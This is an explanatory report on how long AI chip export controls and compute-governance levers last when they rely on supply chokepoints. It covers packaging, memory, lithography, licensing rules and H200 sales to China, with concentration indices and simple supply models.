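# How long AI controls last when they depend on a supply chokepoint

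## What is a supply chokepoint, and how does a rule draw force from one?

A supply chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that buyers cannot bypass and that one or a few suppliers or states can block. The supply chain for artificial intelligence hardware has several. Developers train and run their models on AI chips, which are processors built for that work, and nearly all of the best ones depend on a small group of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to these chips and to the machines that make them. Researchers have also proposed using the chokepoints more broadly, to let governments watch or restrain AI development wherever it happens. Either way, the government needs a lever, meaning a rule or power that changes what AI developers or states can do. How long the lever works depends on why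 the chokepoint it relies on is hard to bypass.

### From design to data center

Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), but a much shorter list is enough to locate the chokepoints. Most of the market shares below are 2025 figures from *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), where Akimitsu compiled them from industry trackers. Several are analysts' estimates.

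The chain begins when engineers design a chip's circuits in specialised software, and three firms sell 74 percent of that software. The largest designer of AI processors is Nvidia, an American company with about 86 percent of the market. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

In the factory, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, comes from ASML and from Japan. The finished wafer holds many logic dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic.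 Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for making leading-edge logic dies.

A logic die sits idle unless data reach it fast enough, so each one needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all HBM. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the memory into one AI chip. TSMC does about 90 percent of this packaging, using a process it calls CoWoS.

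Data center operators mount the chips in servers and wire thousands of them together. Three cloud companies hold 63 percent of the market for renting out computing infrastructure. The last input is electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. No firm dominates electricity, but a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008.

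### Shortage and exclusive supply

People in the industry describe "bottlenecks" at nearly all of these steps, but the word covers two conditions that change very differently over time. A shortage occurs when demand exceeds current capacity, and it ends when existing suppliers expand. Exclusive supply means that only one or a few firms can make the product, whether or not it is in short supply.

Electricity for data centers is in short supply but hardly exclusive, since many companies know how to build a power plant. ASML is the only seller of EUV lithography machines, and would remain so even if it had unsold machines. Packaging can be both scarce and exclusive. If TSMC doubles its packaging lines, the waiting list may disappear, but customers will still have to go to TSMC.

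At any moment, one input, called the binding constraint, limits total output, and more of any other input adds nothing. A cap on packaging reduces the world's production of AI chips only while packaging is the binding constraint. If memory is the constraint instead, the same cap may change nothing. The binding constraint has changed more than once since 2023, which is a problem for any rule that targets a single input.

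A chokepoint ends when existing suppliers expand, new ones enter, or users switch to a substitute. Expansion ends a shortage but not exclusive supply. Entry ends exclusive supply, as a fourth maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would if its product were good enough. Substitution removes the need for the product. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of international trade, and Germany tried to develop wireless in response to British control of submarine cables.

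A rule that works by rationing something scarce loses force as soon as suppliers expand production. If the rule instead depends on buyers having no alternative, it can survive any expansion by existing suppliers, but it fails when buyers can turn to new suppliers or substitutes.

### What a government can do at a chokepoint

The cable example comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the standard account of how states exploit such positions. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to grow hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state can also read the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can watch everyone else.

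A central position does not automatically let a state watch others or cut them off. The state also needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can compel the firms running it. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two cases. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both watch and exclude others, as long as they agreed. With internet traffic, the United States could watch without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. When the hubs lie in several countries, as they do in the chip supply chain, those countries have to act together.

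The theory may apply less well to chips than to finance and the internet, where Farrell and Newman tested it. They mention global supply chains only as anecdotal evidence. Part of their reason for expecting hubs to last is that users gain from being where the other users are. A bank that leaves the common messaging system on its own can no longer use it to reach other banks, whereas a chip designer that finds a second packaging plant can use it even if no other designer switches. Returns to scale and accumulated know-how also apply to chip factories, but how long they protect a supplier has to be assessed for each product.

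In practice a government at a chokepoint can deny supply, allocate it among buyers, attach conditions to it, or observe who is buying and for what. One American licensing rule does all four. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) comes from the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, and it concerns sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Exports of more powerful chips stay under a "presumption of denial", which means that officials start from refusal. For the H200 class, officials now decide case by case, provided the exporter meets a list of requirements:

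- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave, and the buyer must screen its own customers.
- The exporter must hand over a list of remote users who are located in, or whose parent companies have headquarters in, China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

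These requirements would lose force at different rates. The certificate about delayed orders matters only while chips or factory capacity are scarce. Once TSMC has enough capacity for every customer, any exporter can sign it. The laboratory test and the list of users can work without a shortage, as long as buyers still want the American chip enough to put up with them.

### Licences and the foreign direct product rule

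These controls work through export licences. A seller first has to establish whether an item falls under American jurisdiction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, jurisdiction does not by itself create a duty to obtain a licence; that depends on other parts of the regulations. Jurisdiction covers goods located in the United States and goods of American origin anywhere. The foreign direct product rule extends it to certain goods made abroad, if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies to shipments to any destination, and the version for chipmaking equipment applies to shipments to Macau and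 a list of countries that includes China.

The rule dates from 1959 and for sixty years covered little beyond military items and satellites. *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, traces its growth from 2020, when the first Trump administration applied it to the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created further versions aimed at the production of advanced chips, alongside new controls on HBM. The rule can also reach ordinary goods. Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, made hard disks in Singapore on machines that were themselves the product of controlled technology. The US government brought an enforcement action over its sales of these disks to Huawei, even though the disks were not sensitive. *Out of Control* argues that the versions aimed at listed companies, which apply whatever the product,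 probably violate international law or soon will, though it rates the chances of a successful challenge as low. It objects much less to versions limited to products that the government has identified as sensitive, including the one for advanced chips.

The rule applies only where American technology is used, which affects how long it can last. A foreign factory that replaced every controlled American tool and program would no longer be covered. The rule therefore depends on those tools and programs being hard to replace, which is another chokepoint one step further up the supply chain.

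### Holding back a rival, or governing AI in general

Khan's purpose was to hold back a rival state. The brief recommended that the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and other allies deny China the equipment and materials for making advanced chips, so that China would keep importing the chips themselves. The allies would then sell those chips freely for peaceful commercial use but refuse to sell them for dangerous military systems or repressive surveillance. China's dependence on imports gave the allies leverage, and the equipment controls were meant to preserve it. Because this kind of plan does not require a chip shortage, its backers can welcome new factories in Taiwan or Arizona. The plan would fail if a Chinese toolmaker developed a competitive product.

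The other aim is to restrain or monitor AI development as such, including development by companies at home. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the idea its fullest early statement, with credit to earlier work by Tim Hwang. They compare computing power ("compute") with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, and argue that compute is far easier to govern. It has four properties that matter:

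- **Detectable.** Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, with power and cooling to match.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- **Produced through a concentrated supply chain.** A few firms dominate several key steps, and supply is hard to increase quickly.

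The paper argues that these properties give governments three powers: they can see who is developing what, influence how compute is allocated, and enforce rules. It concedes that finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it, that some data centers may be underground, and that training spread over many sites could be harder to detect.

Detectability, excludability and quantifiability are properties of the hardware, so they would remain even if there were ten suppliers. Concentration depends on the market, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it "could change over time". They also think it strengthens the other three properties, since a regulator can keep track of one TSMC more easily than ten. If the chokepoint eased, compute would therefore be harder to govern, but not ungovernable.

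The same event can also affect the two aims differently. When TSMC expands, a policy of holding back China is unaffected as long as the chips go elsewhere, but a policy of slowing AI through scarcity loses most of its effect. When a capable Chinese supplier enters the market, the policy against China is seriously weakened. General monitoring could continue, but it would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

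### How concentrated is each step?

Akimitsu put the layers of the AI supply chain on a single scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. With sᵢ as the market share of participant i, written as a fraction of one, the index is

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give the 4,174 that Akimitsu reports. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

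| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

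The table lists gallium, a metal used in some chips, by country share because a state holds the power to close that step. Gallium is also the best illustration of Akimitsu's argument about cost. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the quantity of it in each unit. The input's share of cost is θ = px/C, and a one percent rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by θ percent. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would then add a tenth of one percent to that cost. But the chip can't be made at any price without the quantity x, so the danger with a cheap input is losing the supply, and a rise in its price matters little.

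Taxing an input that makes up a small share of total cost would have little effect, but refusing export licences for it could stop a production line. The small share also weakens the control in the longer run, because chipmakers can afford to pay a new supplier many times the old price. Electricity is the largest single cost of operating a model, but its share of the total is small once hardware is included, so the threat is again to cut off access.

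The index in the table measures shares of present sales, so it does not rank chokepoints by how long they will last. A competitor whose factory is still under construction counts for zero. If TSMC doubled its packaging output and kept 90 percent of the market, the shortage could end while the index stayed at 8,100. Electricity has no score, although Akimitsu treats the queue for grid connections as a binding constraint on new data centers.

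Gallium and EUV lithography are less than 2 percent apart on the index, but the gallium chokepoint would be much easier to relieve. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. One assessment that Akimitsu cites puts the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production, and recovering gallium at the alumina plants requires extra equipment but no new mine or refinery. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan produced gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A new entrant mostly needs a buyer who will keep paying its price after China cuts its own. An entrant in EUV lithography, by contrast, has to reproduce a machine that, as Sastry and colleagues note, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

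## What happens to a rule when supply catches up?

How much a rule on one input matters depends on the supply of all the others. For each input, let K be the number of AI chips a year that its supply would allow if everything else were plentiful. Yearly output is then the smallest of these numbers:

Output = min(K_packaging, K_memory, K_logic, K_power)

In this hypothetical example, packaging initially limits world output to 4 million chips a year. A government rule that cuts packaging by 25 percent lowers output by 1 million chips, to 3 million.

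| Millions of chips a year (invented) | At the start | Packaging doubles | Memory and logic grow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging allows | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Memory allows | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Logic allows | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Power allows | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Output without the rule | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Output with packaging cut by 25% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Chips lost to the rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When packaging capacity doubles to 8 million chips, output rises only to 5 million, because memory is now the limit. The same 25 percent cut leaves enough packaging for 6 million chips, still above the 5 million limit, so output doesn't fall. A cut now has to exceed 37.5 percent (1 − 5/8) to reduce output, and it has to reach 50 percent to remove 1 million chips again.

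The last column shows that a rule can also regain its force without being amended. If memory and logic grow while power stays the same, the old 25 percent cut again means 1 million fewer chips.

How long the rule keeps working also depends on its wording. A fixed ceiling of 3 million packaged chips a year would at first have the same effect as the 25 percent cut. After packaging capacity doubles, the ceiling would hold output at 3 million when memory supply allows 5 million, so the reduction would grow to 2 million chips. A ceiling still limits output after packaging expands because it forbids firms to use their new capacity. To enforce it, the government needs authority over every packaging plant, including any that open later. Firms also have more reason to seek exemptions with each packaging line they leave idle.

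The model assumes that every chip needs a fixed mix of inputs, but buyers can change the mix. In October 2026 the memory maker SK Hynix told investors that some customers were moving from 12-layer memory stacks to 8-layer ones. The company explained this as a way to build more AI chips from a limited supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). A cut in memory supply would therefore reduce chip output by less than the model implies, though some of the chips would have less memory.

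### Refusing to supply one country

The arithmetic is different when the only outside supplier is barred from selling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country needs 1 million AI chips a year, makes 50,000 itself and could buy the rest only from a foreign firm whose government forbids the sale. If that firm doubles its output, the country still gets nothing from it. The country gets more chips only if someone else supplies them, most likely its own industry. If domestic production doubles every year, it reaches 800,000 chips in year four and 1.6 million in year five, when the control no longer limits the country.

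That result depends on the need staying at 1 million. If the need also doubles every year, it reaches 32 million in year five, and the country's 1.6 million chips are still only 5 percent of it. More generally, let N be the need, S the country's own production, and g_N and g_S the factors by which each grows per year. Production catches up after

T = ln(N/S) ÷ ln(g_S/g_N) years

provided that production grows faster than need. With production doubling from the same starting point, the control lasts as follows:

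| Yearly change in need | Years until own production covers it |
|---|---|
| Halves | 2.2 |
| Stays the same | 4.3 |
| Grows by 50% | 10.4 |
| Doubles | Never |

A denial control lasts as long as the amount and quality of hardware needed to keep up with the frontier of AI keep rising. So far, they have risen fast. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, also a Washington think tank, estimates that the world's production of AI computing power more than triples each year. If a country could meet 5 percent of a need growing at either rate and only doubled its output each year, it would meet less than 1 percent after five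 years.

The quality of the chips may also help the control. Huawei expects its future chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. But that forecast is about individual chips, and a country can partly make up for weak chips by producing more of them.

Which row of the table applies depends on what the control is for. If the aim is to keep a rival's AI industry behind, the computing the rival needs to catch up rises as the leaders advance. If the aim is to keep a state from one particular dangerous capability, the computing it needs is fixed at first and then falls, since developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. This second kind of control could stop working within a few years, even while the state falls further behind the leaders overall. The two policies described earlier, holding back a rival and restraining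 AI in general, are also in tension. A government that slowed AI development everywhere would also slow the growth in the computing a rival needs, so the rival would catch up sooner.

### The constraint has moved since 2023

The binding constraint on real AI chips has shifted much as it does in the invented example. According to CNAS, it was advanced packaging in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 the most common constraint was power for data centers, and in 2026 it became the production of the chips themselves, with logic wafers and memory in tightest supply. Meanwhile, TSMC had expanded its packaging lines so much that SemiAnalysis called packaging "tight but easing". A modest cut in packaging imposed in 2023 would probably have lost much of its effect on world output by 2024.

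The rule would have kept some of its force, because firms hold different contracts and run into different limits. Late in 2025, Microsoft still named energy as its main concern. Early in 2026, OpenAI executives said their constraint had shifted from power to chips, while a shortage of chip packaging reportedly led analysts to lower their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million. In March 2026, IFP found packaging, memory and logic all oversubscribed at once. In practice, a rule on an input that has become easier to get tends to weaken gradually, whereas in the model it loses its effect all at once.

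New supply comes slowly, mainly because a chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Chipmakers also started late. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, yet TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. CNAS attributes this to their past experience of overbuilding. During the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting some, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle plants. The memory industry has been through many cycles in which high prices attract investment and the new factories open after demand has peaked. There were more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s, and three main ones remain. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

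One shortage can also lead to another. A company that expects to run short of power will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. For several years AI firms could get around the lack of new factories by outbidding phone and computer makers for existing capacity, but there is less and less of that capacity left to buy. SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures IFP cites, that AI will take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

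### Where things stood in autumn 2026

Suppliers have pushed back their forecasts of when supply will meet demand. In April 2026 Wei expected that to happen in 2027. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that by October TSMC was telling investors supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC said that it had checked its customers' finances, their data center construction and the available electricity, and that demand still exceeded supply. If so, chips were still scarcer than power. In late November DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) again described advanced chip capacity as short of demand.

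The date is later for memory, which SK Hynix expects to be in short supply until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, and that it had in effect sold everything it would make through 2029.

Sellers made these statements to investors, and TSMC made its statement during a fall in chip shares, so they deserve some skepticism. SK Hynix's "sold out" also includes orders still under negotiation; signed contracts cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But the contracts require deposits, which makes double ordering less likely than it was during the pandemic.

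*台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Its second plant in Arizona should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 percent a year, so even if growth speeds up considerably, capacity may still fall short of demand.

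SK Hynix is hurrying to build the shells of new factories but will open their clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, describe this as the company's answer to the risk of a glut. So a handful of firms partly decide when the shortage ends, for commercial reasons. A regulator whose rule needs the shortage is relying on these firms to expand cautiously, and has little say in whether they do.

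### Is each chip sold abroad one fewer at home?

Because chips are in short supply, American supporters of export controls can argue, as CNAS does, that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. Whether that is true of a particular sale depends on where the chip comes from and what would have happened to it otherwise. IFP analyzed this question for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

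Selling China a chip already in stock deprives American buyers only if one of them would have bought it at the same price. IFP found the evidence on this weak. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its combined sales of H200s and the older H100s had dropped from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Well-funded American customers wanted the newer Blackwell chips. However, rents for H200s already running in data centers were rising, and Chinese buyers were reportedly being offered new ones at about $27,000 each, against $30,000 to $34,000 on the American online market. An American firm might well have bought at the Chinese price, but large customers negotiate private discounts, so only Nvidia and its buyers know.

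The case is much stronger for newly made chips. A new H200 for China takes capacity from American buyers if three conditions hold:

- It shares at least one input with chips made for them.
- That input is scarce.
- The input would otherwise have gone into their chips.

IFP judged all three highly likely in 2026. The H200 uses the same type of memory stack as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, but needs six stacks where the B200 needs eight. Making 100,000 H200s could therefore delay 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is so much faster, American buyers would lose 1.7 times the computing power that China gained. IFP presents this estimate as an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply at all.

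Nvidia's conduct supports the argument. In March 2026, with H200 sales to China stalled, the company moved its reserved TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had ordered. It had already made about 250,000 H200s that year.

The argument that a chip sold abroad means one fewer at home can still hold after any one input stops being scarce. In the invented example, doubling packaging capacity raised output only from 4 million to 5 million chips, because memory then became the limit. If buyers wanted 10 million, each export would still have left one fewer chip at home. The argument stops holding when total output meets demand. If every input allowed 12 million chips and buyers at home and abroad wanted 10 million in total, exporting 500,000 would take nothing from anyone. IFP accepts that further H200 production would not affect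 other chips if TSMC and the memory makers had spare capacity. Based on the suppliers' forecasts from October, that is unlikely before 2028 and may not happen until 2030.

Over a longer period, exports could even increase domestic supply, because steady foreign orders give chipmakers a reason to build factories. CNAS makes the related point that weak orders discourage chipmakers from expanding. The objection carries little weight for 2026, when order books were full and the obstacle to expansion was construction time. It would matter more in a normal market.

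CNAS does not apply its argument to every export. It wants the United States to sell aggressively to allies, although those chips leave the country too. It says most of them go into data centers that American firms build abroad and use for their own business. So CNAS cares more about who controls a chip than where it is, and that concern does not depend on a shortage.

### First call for American buyers

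Congress came close to writing the one-fewer-chip argument into law. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to fill all outstanding American orders before selling advanced chips abroad. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass the annual defense bill with this measure attached (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

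The White House already opposed the GAIN AI Act. *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), from the law firm Akin Gump, reported that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had urged Republican senators to drop the measure, and that the administration thought it would undercut a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology. By December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the measure had lost momentum. Negotiators then left it out of the final bill, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, confirmed. In March 2026, IFP described the GAIN AI Act as an earlier effort, alongside a newer proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act.

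The act would have stopped restricting sales once American customers had no unfilled orders, even if no one repealed it, because it only required sellers to serve those customers first. That design is sensible if the goal is only to get American firms their chips, but it is a serious flaw if the goal is to limit China's computing power, because the restriction would disappear just as chips became plentiful.

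The exporter's certificate in the January 2026 licensing rule for the H200 is a weaker version of the same idea. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly sign it while all AI chips draw on the same scarce capacity. The government still granted licences for sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The condition therefore did not stop the trade when it should have been hardest to meet.

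### What became of the H200 sales

The trade then largely stopped for another reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on the company's 17 November earnings call that it was no longer shipping licensed chips in the H200 family to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason, but the Chinese government had restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips were reportedly in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

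Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the price of $27,000 per chip reported earlier in the year, that would be about 89,000 chips. IFP estimated that the American rule could allow up to a million in total, and Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than two million. China's import policy therefore seems to have limited sales more than the American cap did, at least in the autumn.

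The chips in Hong Kong also fit poorly with the one-fewer-chip argument. Their logic dies and memory are already used up, so stopping shipments does not free either for an American chip. Whether American buyers lost anything depends largely on when Nvidia made the chips. The old stock of 700,000 had found few buyers outside China, but chips from the 2026 production run probably did displace newer ones.

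### Reasons that survive the shortage

Several reasons for restricting sales don't depend on American customers waiting for chips. The most developed is about the balance of computing power between the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, argues that a national lead in computing power compounds because more chips make better AI products, which bring in revenue to reinvest in research. On this view, the important question is whether China buys a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The argument still applies in a glut, but with less force, because a refused sale then only limits China's computing power, while during a shortage it can also add to America's.

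A second reason is competition further along the supply chain. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that a customer with American chips can train and run non-American models on them. Exports may therefore help Nvidia while giving American developers of models and applications stronger rivals. Another concern is military and repressive uses. CNAS stresses that extra chips can support these uses even if they go to harmless customers, because they free other computing power for everybody else. In both cases the harm depends on what the buyer can do with the chips, so a larger supply at home does not remove it.

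The main reply is that selling American chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American hardware and takes business away from Chinese chipmakers. That argument does not depend on a shortage either. CNAS (2025) answered it by contrasting chips with electricity. A utility can keep control over supply and price, but a chip is bought once and runs whatever code its owner chooses, and developers can move to domestic hardware later. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 give this answer some support, since Chinese companies want the chip and the government is evidently unwilling to let their dependence grow. The restrictions do not show how much faster China's chipmakers improve when American chips are unavailable.

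In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to advanced American chips in data centers outside the restricted countries (BIS 2026). Its stated purpose is to prevent customers from getting around existing limits by renting chips they cannot import. That purpose would still apply if TSMC and the memory makers caught up with demand.

However, enforcing such rules may become harder politically. While chips are scarce, a blocked sale costs the seller little because another customer is waiting; Nvidia could switch its H200 capacity to Vera Rubin within weeks. Once chips are plentiful, a blocked sale means lost revenue. In an early example, Washington opened the Chinese market to the H200 after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, when the company had hundreds of thousands of the chips unsold.

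## How long do controls on memory and chip packaging last?

Packaging limited the world's output of AI chips in 2023, and memory was one of the inputs limiting it by 2026. The United States has placed controls on both. The memory controls will probably last longer, because Chinese firms can already package AI processors but cannot yet make good high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume.

### How CoWoS works and why it ran short

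CoWoS is short for chip on wafer on substrate, which is also the order of assembly. In the original version, TSMC starts with an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries wiring. It attaches the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer with microscopic solder bumps. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a larger base that connects the chip to a circuit board. The interposer's wiring is much finer than a circuit board's, so data can travel between memory and logic along thousands of parallel lines.

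Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging, as CNAS notes, and comparatively few other products do. That probably explains why packaging capacity ran out first. AI firms could outbid phone and computer makers for logic dies and memory, but CoWoS had few other buyers to outbid, so TSMC had to build new lines.

TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity quickly. In October 2024 its chief executive, Wei, told investors that the company was more than doubling capacity that year, would probably double it again in 2025, and still could not meet demand. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), citing a Taiwanese trade outlet, puts capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028 if TSMC carries out its plans. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of 200,000 or more in 2027. Toolmakers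 need at least seven to nine months to deliver the equipment. The industry worries about that delay, but it is shorter than the two to four years that a new chip factory takes.

Because of this expansion, SemiAnalysis described packaging as "tight but easing" in spring 2026, though it was also comparing packaging with memory and logic wafers, which had become scarcer. TSMC did most of the expansion itself, so it kept its share of about 90 percent.

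The easing did not last. In July, Wei responded to a question about a competing Intel process by saying that CoWoS capacity was "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* again described CoWoS as one of the tightest steps in the AI supply chain. TSMC has not confirmed the price increase, and Wei, as its chief executive, had good reason to stress demand when asked about a competitor. But the delays in tool deliveries also suggest that capacity remained tight.

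These figures allow a rough estimate of what a cap on packaging would achieve. Suppose a government cut CoWoS output by 25 percent when capacity was 130,000 wafers a month, and capacity then grew to 200,000 within a year. Output would return to its old level after about eight months. It would still be 25 percent below what TSMC could otherwise have packaged, but that shortfall matters only while packaging is the bottleneck. The main threat to such a cap is therefore TSMC's own expansion over one to two years, although a new surge in demand can restore the cap's effect.

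### Other places to package a chip

Customers who cannot wait for TSMC have begun to look elsewhere. One alternative is Intel's EMIB process, which replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate where two dies meet. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the large cloud companies are also turning to Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. It is unclear how much work has left TSMC.

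Where these alternatives to TSMC are based matters more to the American government than how many there are. Intel and Amkor are American companies, and UMC is based in Taiwan, whose government cooperates with Washington. If they took a third of the market, a rule that named only TSMC would leave a large gap in the controls. Covering every packager within American jurisdiction would avoid that large gap, but officials would have more firms to supervise.

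JCET, China's largest chip packager, presented a design for packaging HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, at a trade fair in 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that JCET lacks the capacity to manufacture it and can only hand the technology to others. Huawei nevertheless gets its Ascend processors packaged, including the 910C, which holds eight HBM stacks. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates Chinese output by assuming that 70 percent of packaged AI chips work. TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98 percent, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that China loses many good dies and memory stacks during packaging, though not that cutting it off from foreign packaging would stop production.

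### Packagers as inspectors

A packaging firm can also check what a chip is, because it handles the finished product. A foundry, which is a company such as TSMC that manufactures other firms' designs, makes bare dies and may not know what they will become. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025.

Under the rule, officials presume that any logic die made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is for a restricted data center chip. The companies involved can rebut the presumption in three ways:

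- The chip's designer is on an approved list or meets the conditions for authorised designers.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and confirms that it is small enough.
- An outside packager that the Bureau has approved confirms the same.

A chip is "small enough" if its finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The packager can estimate the number by multiplying the area of the logic dies by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. For example, at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion would fill 300 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and its memory stacks are visible before the package is closed, so an honest packager could hardly mistake it for a chip under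 the limit.

These controls don't depend on a shortage of packaging capacity. If half of TSMC's packaging lines stood idle, a designer without approval would still have to send its dies through a firm on the list. New packaging capacity at Intel or Amkor adds checkpoints, provided the Bureau approves and audits those firms. A glut would weaken the controls somewhat, because a packager with idle machines has more reason to accept a doubtful customer, and the Bureau would then need more inspectors.

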